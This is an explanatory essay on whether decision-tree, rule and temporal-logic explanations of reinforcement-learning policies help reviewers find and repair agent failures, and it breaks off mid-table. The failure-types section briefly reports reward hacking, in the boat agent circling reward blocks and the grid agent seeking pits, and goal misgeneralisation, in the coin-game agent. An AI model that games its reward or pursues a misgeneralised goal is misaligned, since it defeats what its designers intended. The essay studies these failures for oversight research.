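# Do explanations of an agent's misbehaviour help human reviewers understand and correct it?

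## What is explained, and what a reviewer has to do with it

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of learned agents understandable to people. A learned agent is a program that has picked up its behaviour through trial and error, such as software that steers a simulated car or plays a video game. Many of these agents store what they have learned as the weights of a neural network, which are thousands of numbers or more that nobody can read as a description of what the agent will do. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to write the behaviour down, such as decision trees, lists of rules and logical formulas, which a person can in principle go through line by line.

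The question is whether explanations of an agent's failures help reviewers understand those failures better, how anyone could tell, and whether the understanding leads to a correction. A failure is behaviour that goes against what the agent's designers or users intended, even if it earns reward. A reviewer is a person who inspects an agent's behaviour to judge or correct it.

### How an agent learns to act

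In reinforcement learning the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. The policy is the mapping from the situation the agent observes to the action it takes. One run from a starting state to an end, such as a crash or a time limit, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward over an episode, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as a discounted sum:

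$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The designers write the reward, and they may put very little into it. In highway-env, a simple driving simulator common in this research, it is mostly a speed term minus a collision term, as the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page sets out:

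$$R = a\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - b \cdot \text{collision}$$

The default rewards and timings are on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page. The car earns 0.4 per decision at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), less at lower speeds and nothing at 20. It loses 1 for a collision and can earn up to 0.1 for keeping right. It makes one decision per second, and an episode lasts 40 seconds. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), which uses the same simulator, lists the agent's five possible actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before.

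The developers deliberately left the distance from the car in front out of this reward. They expect the agent to learn to follow at a safe distance, since the car ahead might brake at any moment and a collision reduces the agent's reward.

### A car that keeps its speed

Suppose a car trained in a simulator of this kind learns the policy shown in the tree below. The car is hypothetical, but the numbers are the simulator's defaults.

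```
Is the car ahead closer than 20 metres?
|-- no:  speed up
|-- yes: Is the left lane free?
         |-- yes: move left
         |-- no:  keep speed
```

To read the tree, start at the top, answer each question and follow the branch until it ends in an action (a leaf).

Now suppose the car is travelling at its top speed of 30 metres per second. The car ahead is 30 metres away and travels at 29 metres per second, and a van stays alongside in the left lane the whole time. For the first eleven decisions the car ahead is at least 20 metres away, so the action is "speed up", which has no effect at top speed. At second 11 the gap is 19 metres and the left lane is not free, so the action is "keep speed". The action stays the same for nineteen decisions in a row, and at second 30 the car hits the one in front.

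Each of the nineteen decisions earned the full speed reward, and none did visible harm until the last. Even at second 29, light braking would have prevented the crash, so it is hard to say which decision caused it. Learning algorithms face a similar difficulty, the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues review. Outcomes arrive late, with little indication of which action brought them about. In their toy example, the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but its first choice alone determines whether it gets the reward. Anyone who studied only the last few moves would miss the one that mattered. People who review agents have the same problem. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) give it as a reason for explaining policies, because wrong actions in systems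 that act step by step often show only in hindsight.

### Kinds of failure

Some agents fail because they lack the skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

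The same agent failed differently when Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order. It followed the bot competently, steering round every obstacle, and was penalised repeatedly. Training had rewarded only the right order, so the reward was not at fault. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its goal does not. Their definition of a goal requires only that the behaviour fit some task well, not that the agent represents or wants anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, a video-game agent trained to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

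In other cases the reward itself is wrong. Google DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing game in which the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. In this example of reward hacking, the agent learned the best policy under that reward, which was to circle and hit the same blocks over and over. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also counts as reward hacking the cases where the reward is reasonable but a glitch in the simulator lets the agent bypass the task, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Designers have to change the reward if it is flawed, but fix the simulator if it has a glitch.

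Fixing a lack of skill can make misbehaviour worse if the agent has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of its surroundings should make an agent less incompetent, but an agent that plans towards the wrong goal will then pursue it more effectively.

The highway car has not learned to slow down, even though slowing down would earn it more reward. If we leave out discounting, the bonus for keeping right and the simulator's final rescaling, the run that ends in a crash earns 30 × 0.4 − 1 = 11. The car would have earned about 14.8 if it had eased off to 29 metres per second at second 11 and followed until the end.

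But if the car ahead starts at 50 metres instead of 30, the episode ends before the crash, with a gap of 10 metres. Each second of "keep speed" has earned 0.4, while easing off would have earned 0.36, so the tree drives better by the reward as written, even though it is tailgating a third of a second behind the car ahead. If training consisted of episodes like this one, the trouble lies in what the designers chose to reward and for how long. Or perhaps the cars ahead always pulled away after a few seconds in training, so that holding speed worked well there and fails only on this road. That would look more like a misgeneralised goal, but the tree is the same in all three cases.

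This also occurs outside the invented example of the car. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, includes a small grid world with pits that the agent is supposed to avoid. When *Q-Learning Lab* set the reward for entering a pit to +20, ending in the nearest pit became the optimal policy, and the agent learned it in all ten training runs. At +5 the agent also went for a pit, although that was not optimal, because it had not trained well enough to find a better policy. *Q-Learning Lab* acknowledges first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

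### Trees, rules and formulas

A rule explanation of the highway car has the same content as the tree, one statement per leaf:

1. If the car ahead is 20 metres away or more, speed up.
2. If it is closer than 20 metres and the left lane is free, move left.
3. If it is closer than 20 metres and the left lane is not free, keep speed.

A logical formula compresses this further. Temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "not" and "if … then", chiefly **G** ("always") and **F** ("eventually"). Rule 3 becomes

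$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \land \lnot\,\text{left\_free}) \rightarrow \text{keep\_speed}\big)$$

Formulas more often state what an agent must or may do than what it does. Lin and colleagues write the German safe-distance rule as

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{precedes} \rightarrow \text{keeps\_safe\_distance}\big)$$

or, in words: whenever another vehicle is in front, keep a safe distance from it. This looks easier to read than the tree, but much of the content sits inside the name "keeps_safe_distance". Unpacked, the safe distance is the car's own braking distance, plus the distance it covers before it reacts, minus the braking distance of the car ahead:

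$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} + v\,t - \frac{u^2}{2c}$$

where $v$ and $u$ are the speeds of the two cars, $b$ and $c$ their hardest braking, and $t$ the reaction time. Suppose the highway car reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, and the car ahead can manage 10. At speeds of 30 and 29 the safe distance comes to about 45 metres. So the tree has a second weakness, besides its last leaf: the 20-metre test comes far too late.

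A formula of this kind also allows many courses of action, whereas a tree picks one action for each situation. Validation means judging whether everything a policy or specification allows matches what was intended, so a person validating the formula has to consider every course of action it allows.

All three forms can be used to describe the whole policy, which researchers call global explanation. A local explanation covers only one decision, for example "The car kept its speed at second 11 because the car ahead was 19 metres away and there was a van on the left". That is true, but a reviewer couldn't learn from it whether the car ever brakes. The reviewer can see from the tree that it never does, since none of the leaves is "slow down". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of actions such as those in the thirty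 seconds before the crash.

It also matters whether the tree is native or a surrogate. A native tree is the policy the agent runs, while a surrogate tree is fitted to imitate another policy, usually a neural network. A surrogate may misrepresent that policy, which Tambwekar and Gombolay call a critical flaw. Its fidelity, which is how often it chooses the same action as the policy it explains, can be high even when it hides an important fault. For example, a car driven by a neural network might be close behind another car and boxed in for 2 per cent of its decisions, and never brake in that situation. A surrogate with "slow down" at that leaf and the network's action everywhere else has a fidelity of 98 per cent, but it hides the failure to brake. Surrogates are still common. Saulières lists 17 works that fit surrogate trees and 10 that learn native ones, though for rules only 2 works fit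 surrogates and 12 learn native ones.

### What a reviewer may have to do

Someone who hands a reviewer the highway car's tree could be asking for any of five things.

The reviewer may have to predict what the agent's car will do next, for example when the car ahead is 15 metres away and there is a van on the left. Anyone who can follow two branches will answer "keep speed", possibly without realising that this is a bad idea.

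Watching the car may not be enough to notice that something is wrong, because a faulty policy sometimes succeeds. Tambwekar and Gombolay showed some participants a video in which a highway car crashes and others a video in which it reaches the finish line, and the same policy produced both. A reviewer with the tree can do better than one who sees only the successful run, but has to notice that "slow down" is missing and know enough about driving to expect it.

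The reviewer may then have to say specifically what the fault is, such as "it does not slow down when it is close behind another car and cannot move left", rather than "it crashes" or "it drives too aggressively". Fault identification here also includes picking out the faulty agent from several.

A reviewer can't diagnose the cause of a fault from the tree alone. As the calculations above show, the same leaf can result from too little training, a reward with no term for distance, or training roads that were too easy. To tell these causes apart, the reviewer needs the reward, the training episodes, or the chance to run the agent under altered conditions, and even a perfectly readable policy contains none of these. This seems to be the largest gap between what trees and rules offer and what a reviewer needs to fix an agent.

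Repair, finally, is a change to the agent, its training or its surroundings after which the failure no longer occurs. A reviewer can change how the car drives by replacing "keep speed" with "slow down" in a native tree, but the same edit to a surrogate has no effect on the driving. Even the native edit is only a partial repair. It prevents the crash at second 30, but at 19 metres the car would still hit the car ahead if that car braked as hard as it could. If the reward is to blame, the designers can add a term for following distance. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes rewards that include a term for keeping a safe time gap. Such terms are far from standard. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) reports that driving rewards have long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions, which leaves the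 risky actions before a collision unaddressed. If the training roads were too easy, they need more variety. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made their agent far more likely to go for it.

Researchers disagree about how far down this list people can get with a readable explanation. Many who build trees and rule-based policies hold that people can check a policy once they can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, object that authors often assert this but rarely test it, and that people often don't understand readable rules. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose judging an explanation by the repairs it allows, on the principle that "to understand a mechanism is to be able to fix it when it breaks".

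## The case that a policy written as a tree or rules can be checked by people

People who build tree policies reason roughly as follows. A tree has a limited number of branches, and each branch gives its conditions and action in full. A reviewer who has read them all knows what the agent will do in every situation, including those that never came up in testing, and can find and change a bad branch. Nobody can do that with the weights of a neural network, and watching the agent is a poor substitute because the situation that triggers the bad branch may not come up for hours.

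The best example for this case comes from Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the positions and movements of the objects on the screen rather than on pixels. They then converted its policy into a tree. Reading the tree showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent, which the game controls, follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated above 0.99.

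Delfosse and colleagues then tested their interpretation by making the opponent's paddle invisible but leaving it in play. The agent did no better than one that moves at random, and conventional network agents failed in the same way. Importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a reviewer who relied on them would have thought nothing was wrong. After the researchers removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained the agent, it could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

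This is close to what the advocates promise, because people read the tree and found a fault that good scores had hidden. But those people had built the agent themselves, and reading the tree only made them suspect the fault. They needed the altered games to confirm it.

### Copying a network into a tree

The Pong tree came from VIPER, an algorithm that copies a trained network into a tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They start from a network because trees are hard to train by trial and error. An earlier method that trained trees this way got only about half the possible reward on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it.

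VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Look up the action the network would take in each of those states, and add the state and the action to a growing collection.
3. Draw a training set from the collection, picking a state more often the more a wrong action could cost there.
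4. Fit a tree to that set with a standard algorithm, which keeps adding whichever yes-or-no test best separates the actions.

After the last round VIPER keeps the tree that did best.

The states have to come from the tree's own driving because the tree copies the network imperfectly, and its small mistakes lead to situations the network never reaches. For example, a network that always brakes early never gets within 20 metres of the car ahead, so a record of its driving doesn't show what to do there. A tree that brakes slightly late gets that close, and step 2 then supplies the action the network would take.

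The weight in step 3 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the agent takes action $a$ once and the network carries on from there. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action.

Suppose a network drives the highway car and, unlike the tree in the earlier example, brakes when it is boxed in. Of 100 recorded states, 98 are on an open road, and in the other 2 the car is close behind another, with a van alongside and 25 seconds left. On the open road the worst action is to slow down, which is worth about 0.2 less than the best action, so each state has a weight of about 0.2. In the boxed-in states, braking and then following is worth about 25 × 0.36 = 9, while steering into the van is worth 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the weight is the difference, 9.6. The total weight is 98 ×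 0.2 = 19.6 for the open-road states and 2 × 9.6 = 19.2 for the boxed-in states, so after resampling the boxed-in states make up about half of the training set instead of 2 per cent. Without the weights, a small tree could get both boxed-in states wrong and still be right 98 times out of 100.

VIPER weights each state by how much reward the network estimates a wrong action there could lose. If the designers left something out of the reward, such as following distance, a state gets no extra weight when the network gets that wrong. VIPER therefore guards against copying errors that lose reward, but a reviewer may be looking for errors that the reward doesn't measure.

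Bastani and colleagues report that the weights also make the trees much smaller. For a perfect score on the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did not find this advantage on the original game, where trees of equal size did about equally well with and without weights. One of several possible reasons they suggest is that their trees use richer tests.

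Even a tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and a reviewer who spent half a minute on each would need more than three hours to read them all. Kohler and colleagues object that people can't work through trees of this size, and that a policy can be transparent without being interpretable. That seems right, but it is a criticism more of how others use VIPER than of VIPER itself, whose designers wanted trees that a computer could verify.

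### Training a tree directly

Silva, Gombolay and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid copying by training the tree itself with gradient descent. This method, the usual one for neural networks, adjusts every number in the policy slightly in whichever direction raises the reward. It doesn't work on an ordinary tree, because small adjustments rarely change what the policy does. If the highway car's threshold moves from 20 metres to 20.1, the action stays the same in nearly every state, so the reward doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

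A differentiable decision tree therefore replaces each yes-or-no test with a soft one. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, write it as

$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(p \cdot x - c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $p$ gives each input a weight, $c$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is. The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of the decision that goes down the "yes" branch. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the policy averages these probabilities across the leaves, weighting each leaf by the share of the decision that reaches it.

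After training, a step called hardening turns the tree into one a person can read. Each test keeps only the input with the largest weight, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Hardening can change what the agent does. Suppose the highway car has learned a soft test for "too close", with a weight of −1 on the gap in metres, 0.9 on the closing speed in metres per second, a threshold of −20 and a sharpness of 1. At a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 10, the test gives σ(−25 + 9 + 20) = σ(4), or about 0.98, and the car almost certainly brakes. The hardened test keeps only the gap and becomes "Is the car ahead closer than 20 metres?" At 25 metres it is not, so the car speeds up, even though at its current closing speed it would hit the car in front in two and a half seconds.

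The average rewards that Silva and colleagues report give an idea of how much this matters in practice (higher is better throughout):

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| Small StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

They describe the hardened trees as competitive with the best networks, which is true for cart-pole and the wildfires but plainly not for the spacecraft. If the developers keep running the soft tree on the spacecraft task and show reviewers the hardened one, the reviewers are looking at a surrogate that performs very differently from the policy in use.

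### What fidelity leaves out

The usual way to check a surrogate is to measure its fidelity. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compute it for a tree $T$ and an original model $f$ on a set of test inputs:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs } x \text{ with } T(x) = f(x)}{\text{number of test inputs}}$$

The score weights every input equally, so the surrogate described earlier could score 98 per cent while hiding a network's failure to brake. Suppose the network makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them when the car is boxed in close behind another. The earlier surrogate, A, differs from the network in those 200. Surrogate B also scores 98 per cent, but it copies the network in the boxed-in states and picks the wrong lane in 200 harmless ones.

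| | Agreement in 9,800 ordinary states | Agreement in 200 boxed-in states | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 9,800 | 0 | 98% |
| Surrogate B | 9,600 | 200 | 98% |

Reviewers who read B can find the fault, but those who read A will believe that the car brakes, and the fidelity score gives them no reason to doubt it. The score may even be perfect if the test set is small. If 2 per cent of states are boxed in and the developers test on 100 states drawn at random, the chance that none is boxed in is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent.

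Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama prove that how often a policy agrees with the best policy can be almost unrelated to the reward it earns. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the best policy is to walk left and step down to a prize just before the end. A policy of always walking left differs from the best one only at that spot, yet it earns nothing. Always walking right is the wrong choice nearly everywhere, but it leads to a prize almost as large as the first.

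A tree that matches the policy in almost every state may still be good enough for some purposes. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, do not regard their trees as approximations, because the trees match the policy in over 99 per cent of sampled states. Their agent moves around a maze of 20 by 20 squares, so a tree would differ from the policy in about four squares at most. That hardly matters when participants only have to predict single moves, but it would matter to someone checking whether the agent ever gets stuck.

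A more direct check is to test the conclusions people draw from the surrogate on the original policy. Bastani, Kim and Bastani did this for the questions in a user study. For a cart-pole policy, every answer that was correct for the tree was also correct for the policy it imitated, though this check covers only the questions that were asked.

### The argument for running the tree itself

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates when the stakes are high. A surrogate that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so one used only to explain the original must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Anyone looking for a fault then has two models to troubleshoot. A policy that is itself a tree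 avoids these problems because the reviewer reads exactly what the agent runs.

Whether a tree is native depends on whether the agent is meant to run it, not on how the tree was made. A VIPER tree starts as a copy of a network, but it is native because its designers intend the agent to run the tree. If the agent kept running the network, the same tree would be a surrogate.

Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match the original's outputs almost perfectly while relying on different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

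The same thing could easily happen in Pong. Since the opponent's paddle and the ball are nearly always at the same height, a surrogate could test the ball's height, agree with the network in almost every ordinary game, and hide the fault that Delfosse and colleagues found. This risk is probably the best reason to prefer native trees for finding failures, because an agent that relies on the wrong inputs is likely to fail in a new setting.

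Rudin calls it a myth that models built as trees from the start must perform worse, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained more from being able to read the results and correct the data. For predicting arrests, a list of three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS.

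But these are single predictions from tables of data, and an agent has to act many times in a row. Trees have a mixed record on such tasks, as the spacecraft shows. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot came close to the network's reward (4,014 against 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes. Kohler and colleagues limited their trees to 64 nodes and matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games, but their trees could not control two of the simulated robots. They also had to allow tests that compare two inputs, such as a paddle's current and previous positions. Developers of native trees seem to have to accept either lower reward or a larger tree, and people can't read a tree with thousands of nodes even though it is native.

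These game-playing trees also need someone to first turn the screen into named quantities. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the inputs for Seaquest, a submarine game, leave out the oxygen level, the agent can't learn to use it. The tree wouldn't mention oxygen either, so a reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

### A machine-checked game of Pong

The main evidence from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama is a proof about a simplified Pong with one paddle at the bottom of the screen and a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests, and they wanted to know whether it could ever lose.

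They wrote the question as a formula. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and each branch of the tree applies when certain inputs are above or below set thresholds, so the game can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from there, and the game never ends. They then used a solver called Z3 to search for a counterexample, a starting state from which the ball does not return in time.

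Z3 found a losing start in which the ball begins near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers examined this case by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, so they added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed the problem, without any change to the tree. After either repair, Z3 proved that no losing start remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

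A solver found the failure. The researchers do not report that anyone had spotted it by reading the tree, though the tree has only 16 leaves. Readability helped afterwards, when experts looking at a losing game had to find the bad action and override it.

The original network did not have this fault, so copying it into a tree introduced the fault. But the researchers could prove that the repaired tree never loses, whereas they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

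A proof of this kind needs an exact model of how the agent's environment behaves. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for the Atari version of Pong, so there they could only check whether small changes to the inputs would change the agent's action. The proof also needs a precise definition of failure. That is easy to write for a game with one way to lose, but designers who forgot following distance when they wrote a car's reward might well forget it again when they define failure.

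### People reading trees

Silva and colleagues gave each of fifteen participants one of their hardened trees, a rule list and a small neural network, all for cart-pole. For each one, participants traced what the agent would do in five situations and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. This was despite the researchers having simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants saw the unsimplified network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

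The paper reports ratings and times but not how many predictions were right, so it shows that people found trees more pleasant and quicker to use, but not whether they understood them better. Participants also didn't have to look for failures. The rule list had some to find, since it averaged only 414 out of 500 in cart-pole, but participants were asked to trace the policy rather than judge it. The same research group has since tested explanations of highway policies on people.

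Bastani, Kim and Bastani came closer to testing whether people can spot a fault. They told 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning that a cart-pole policy should not, in theory, depend on the cart's position, and asked whether the tree met this condition. The tree did depend on position, and most of the students answered correctly. The researchers suggest that the policy came to depend on position because the simulation always starts from a similar position, so position and speed vary together and the policy can use either. The policy might then fail from a different starting position, though they did not test this. The students had an easier job than most reviewers, because the question named the possible fault and they only had to check whether "position" appeared in the tree.

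Another part of their study suggests that the choice between trees and rules matters. The students read a tree and a rule list that imitated a program for predicting diabetes, and had to work out which parts applied to a certain group of patients. With the tree, 91 per cent got this right, compared with 65 per cent with the rule list. Each rule in such a list applies only if none of the rules above it did, so the reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind.

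A physician who had not built the model was also able to propose a cause for a pattern in the diabetes tree. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. The physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The records were consistent with this, since patients in that group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. This explanation took medical knowledge and a look at the data as well as the tree.

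Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate several kinds of readable Pong policy. The practitioners rated the researchers' own kind highest, but these ratings were again opinions. Some tree methods have not had even that much testing. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that, without experiments on people, it is unclear how much easier an earlier method's tree policies are to interpret than a black box.

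## The case that readable rules are often not understood

Sceptics accept that anyone can follow a branch of a small decision tree to its leaf, but they doubt that this is enough to validate a policy. Validation means considering everything the rules allow, and the number of possibilities grows with each added condition and time step. Someone can therefore understand each rule without seeing what the rules allow in combination.

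### What one short formula allows

Suppose designers want the highway car to brake when it gets close to the car ahead, and write

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{close} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{slow\_down}\big)$$

**G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually", so the formula means that whenever the car is close to the one ahead, it slows down at that step or a later one. This sounds like a sensible safety rule.

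Now suppose a run lasts three decisions, the car ahead is close at all of them, and slowing down only at the third comes too late to avoid a crash. At each decision the car either slows down or keeps its speed, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. The formula allows the four that end in "slow down":

| Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow down | slow down | slow down | safe |
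| slow down | keep speed | slow down | safe |
| keep speed | slow down | slow down | safe |
| keep speed | keep speed | slow down | crash |

The crash in the bottom row is enough to make the formula invalid. A reader who pictures only the case where the car brakes at once will see no crash and approve the formula. Deleting **F** would solve the problem, since the car would then have to slow down at every step where the car ahead is close. Deleting **G** instead would leave a rule that applies only if the car ahead is close at the first step.

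With ten decisions instead of three, there are 1,024 sequences. The formula allows 512 of them, and 128 of those crash if the car still has to slow down at one of the first two decisions. With all five of the simulator's actions, the total is nearly 10 million, and for a full episode of 40 decisions it is about 9 × 10²⁷. People reason about whole groups of sequences, such as "everything that ends in 'slow down'", instead of going through them one at a time, which requires knowing exactly what the operators mean.

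A tree fixes the car's own action in each situation, but the reviewer still has to think about what the other cars might do. The highway car's tree has two questions, which can have four combinations of answers at each decision. Over ten decisions, that makes about a million possible histories, though many of these are physically impossible.

### A claim that few had tested

Siu and colleagues searched Web of Science to find out how often researchers check that people can understand temporal logic. They looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret the formulas, but no one except the researchers themselves tried to interpret the formulas the methods produced. Three cited social science in support of their approach, but none built the cited findings into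 the method.

The word "interpretable" in the title of such a paper is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood the formulas. But the count comes from one keyword search in one database, and an untested claim may still be true. The count also leaves out trees written without temporal logic, and a few of the researchers who build those have tested them on people, as the cart-pole studies show.

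One formula that Siu and colleagues quote from this literature shows how little the word may promise:

$$(\phi_1 \land \phi_2) \lor (\lnot\phi_1 \land \phi_3)$$

$$\phi_1 = \mathbf{G}_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69), \quad \phi_2 = \mathbf{G}_{[473,490]}(v_y \ge 3.31), \quad \phi_3 = \mathbf{F}_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$$

The numbers in square brackets are the time limits for each operator. Anyone who knows the notation can translate the rule: if $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then $v_y$ must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490, and otherwise $y$ must drop below 10.54 at some point from 473 to 491. The translation is complete and correct, but a reader who doesn't know the system can't tell whether the rule describes good behaviour.

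When Siu and colleagues did test people, using a game of capture the flag, participants judged only 45 per cent of the specifications correctly.

### Trained readers and everyday reasoning

Perhaps people just need to learn the notation. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who already knew Z, a notation software engineers use to specify programs in logic. On average, they had used Z for more than four years. Most were university staff, and the rest were students and professionals.

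In the experiment on "if … then" rules, 40 participants read short specifications and chose what followed from four options, one of which was that nothing followed. There was no time limit. The specifications concerned either coloured shapes or realistic systems such as a nuclear reactor, but the inferences are the same for a highway rule such as "If the car ahead is close, slow down":

| What the reader learns | What follows | Correct answers |
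|---|---|---|
| The car ahead is close | The agent slows down | 98% |
| The agent slowed down | Nothing | 85% |
| The agent did not slow down | The car ahead was not close | 83% |
| The car ahead is not close | Nothing | 73% |

Nearly everyone could apply a rule forwards, from its condition to its consequence, which is what a prediction task usually requires. They did worst when the rule's condition was false. The rule leaves open whether the agent slows down in that case, but it is tempting to conclude that it doesn't. A reviewer who makes this mistake believes that a specification restricts the agent in situations it doesn't cover, and faults in those situations are likely to go unnoticed.

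Vinter and colleagues found that these mistakes closely matched those psychologists had recorded when people reasoned in ordinary language. Formal training had not replaced everyday habits of reasoning. In one experiment, realistic names raised the average score from 79 to 90 per cent, but there were signs that people judged conclusions by how believable they seemed. In the other three experiments, the group given abstract material did better on many tasks.

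Experienced readers did better. The formula the researchers fitted to their results gives an expert reading realistic material a 96 per cent chance of correctly concluding that, since the agent did not slow down, the car ahead was not close. For a novice reading abstract symbols, it gives about 60 per cent. These figures are rough because the formula accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in the answers.

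Most of these scores are high for a single inference, but a review requires many. If a review required ten independent inferences, each with an 85 per cent chance of being right, the reviewer would get all ten right about one time in five. In practice the errors are not independent, because people tend to make the same ones. In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team may overlook such shared errors even when its members check each other's work.

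According to Siu and colleagues, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) presented their later study of Z as a counterpoint to Vinter's work. Students in a class on specification answered correctly 89 per cent of the time about symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. The score for incomplete operations is worrying if reviewers are expected to notice that a tree has no "slow down" leaf.

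### Misreading "always" and "until"

The research on temporal logic itself began with an embarrassing talk. A roboticist introduced linear temporal logic, the kind that uses "always" and "eventually", and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted, although some of them knew the logic. Two researchers who were there wondered how common such mistakes were. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, first collected errors from a class of 90 students and then tested three further groups, all of whom had met the logic before. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

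| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

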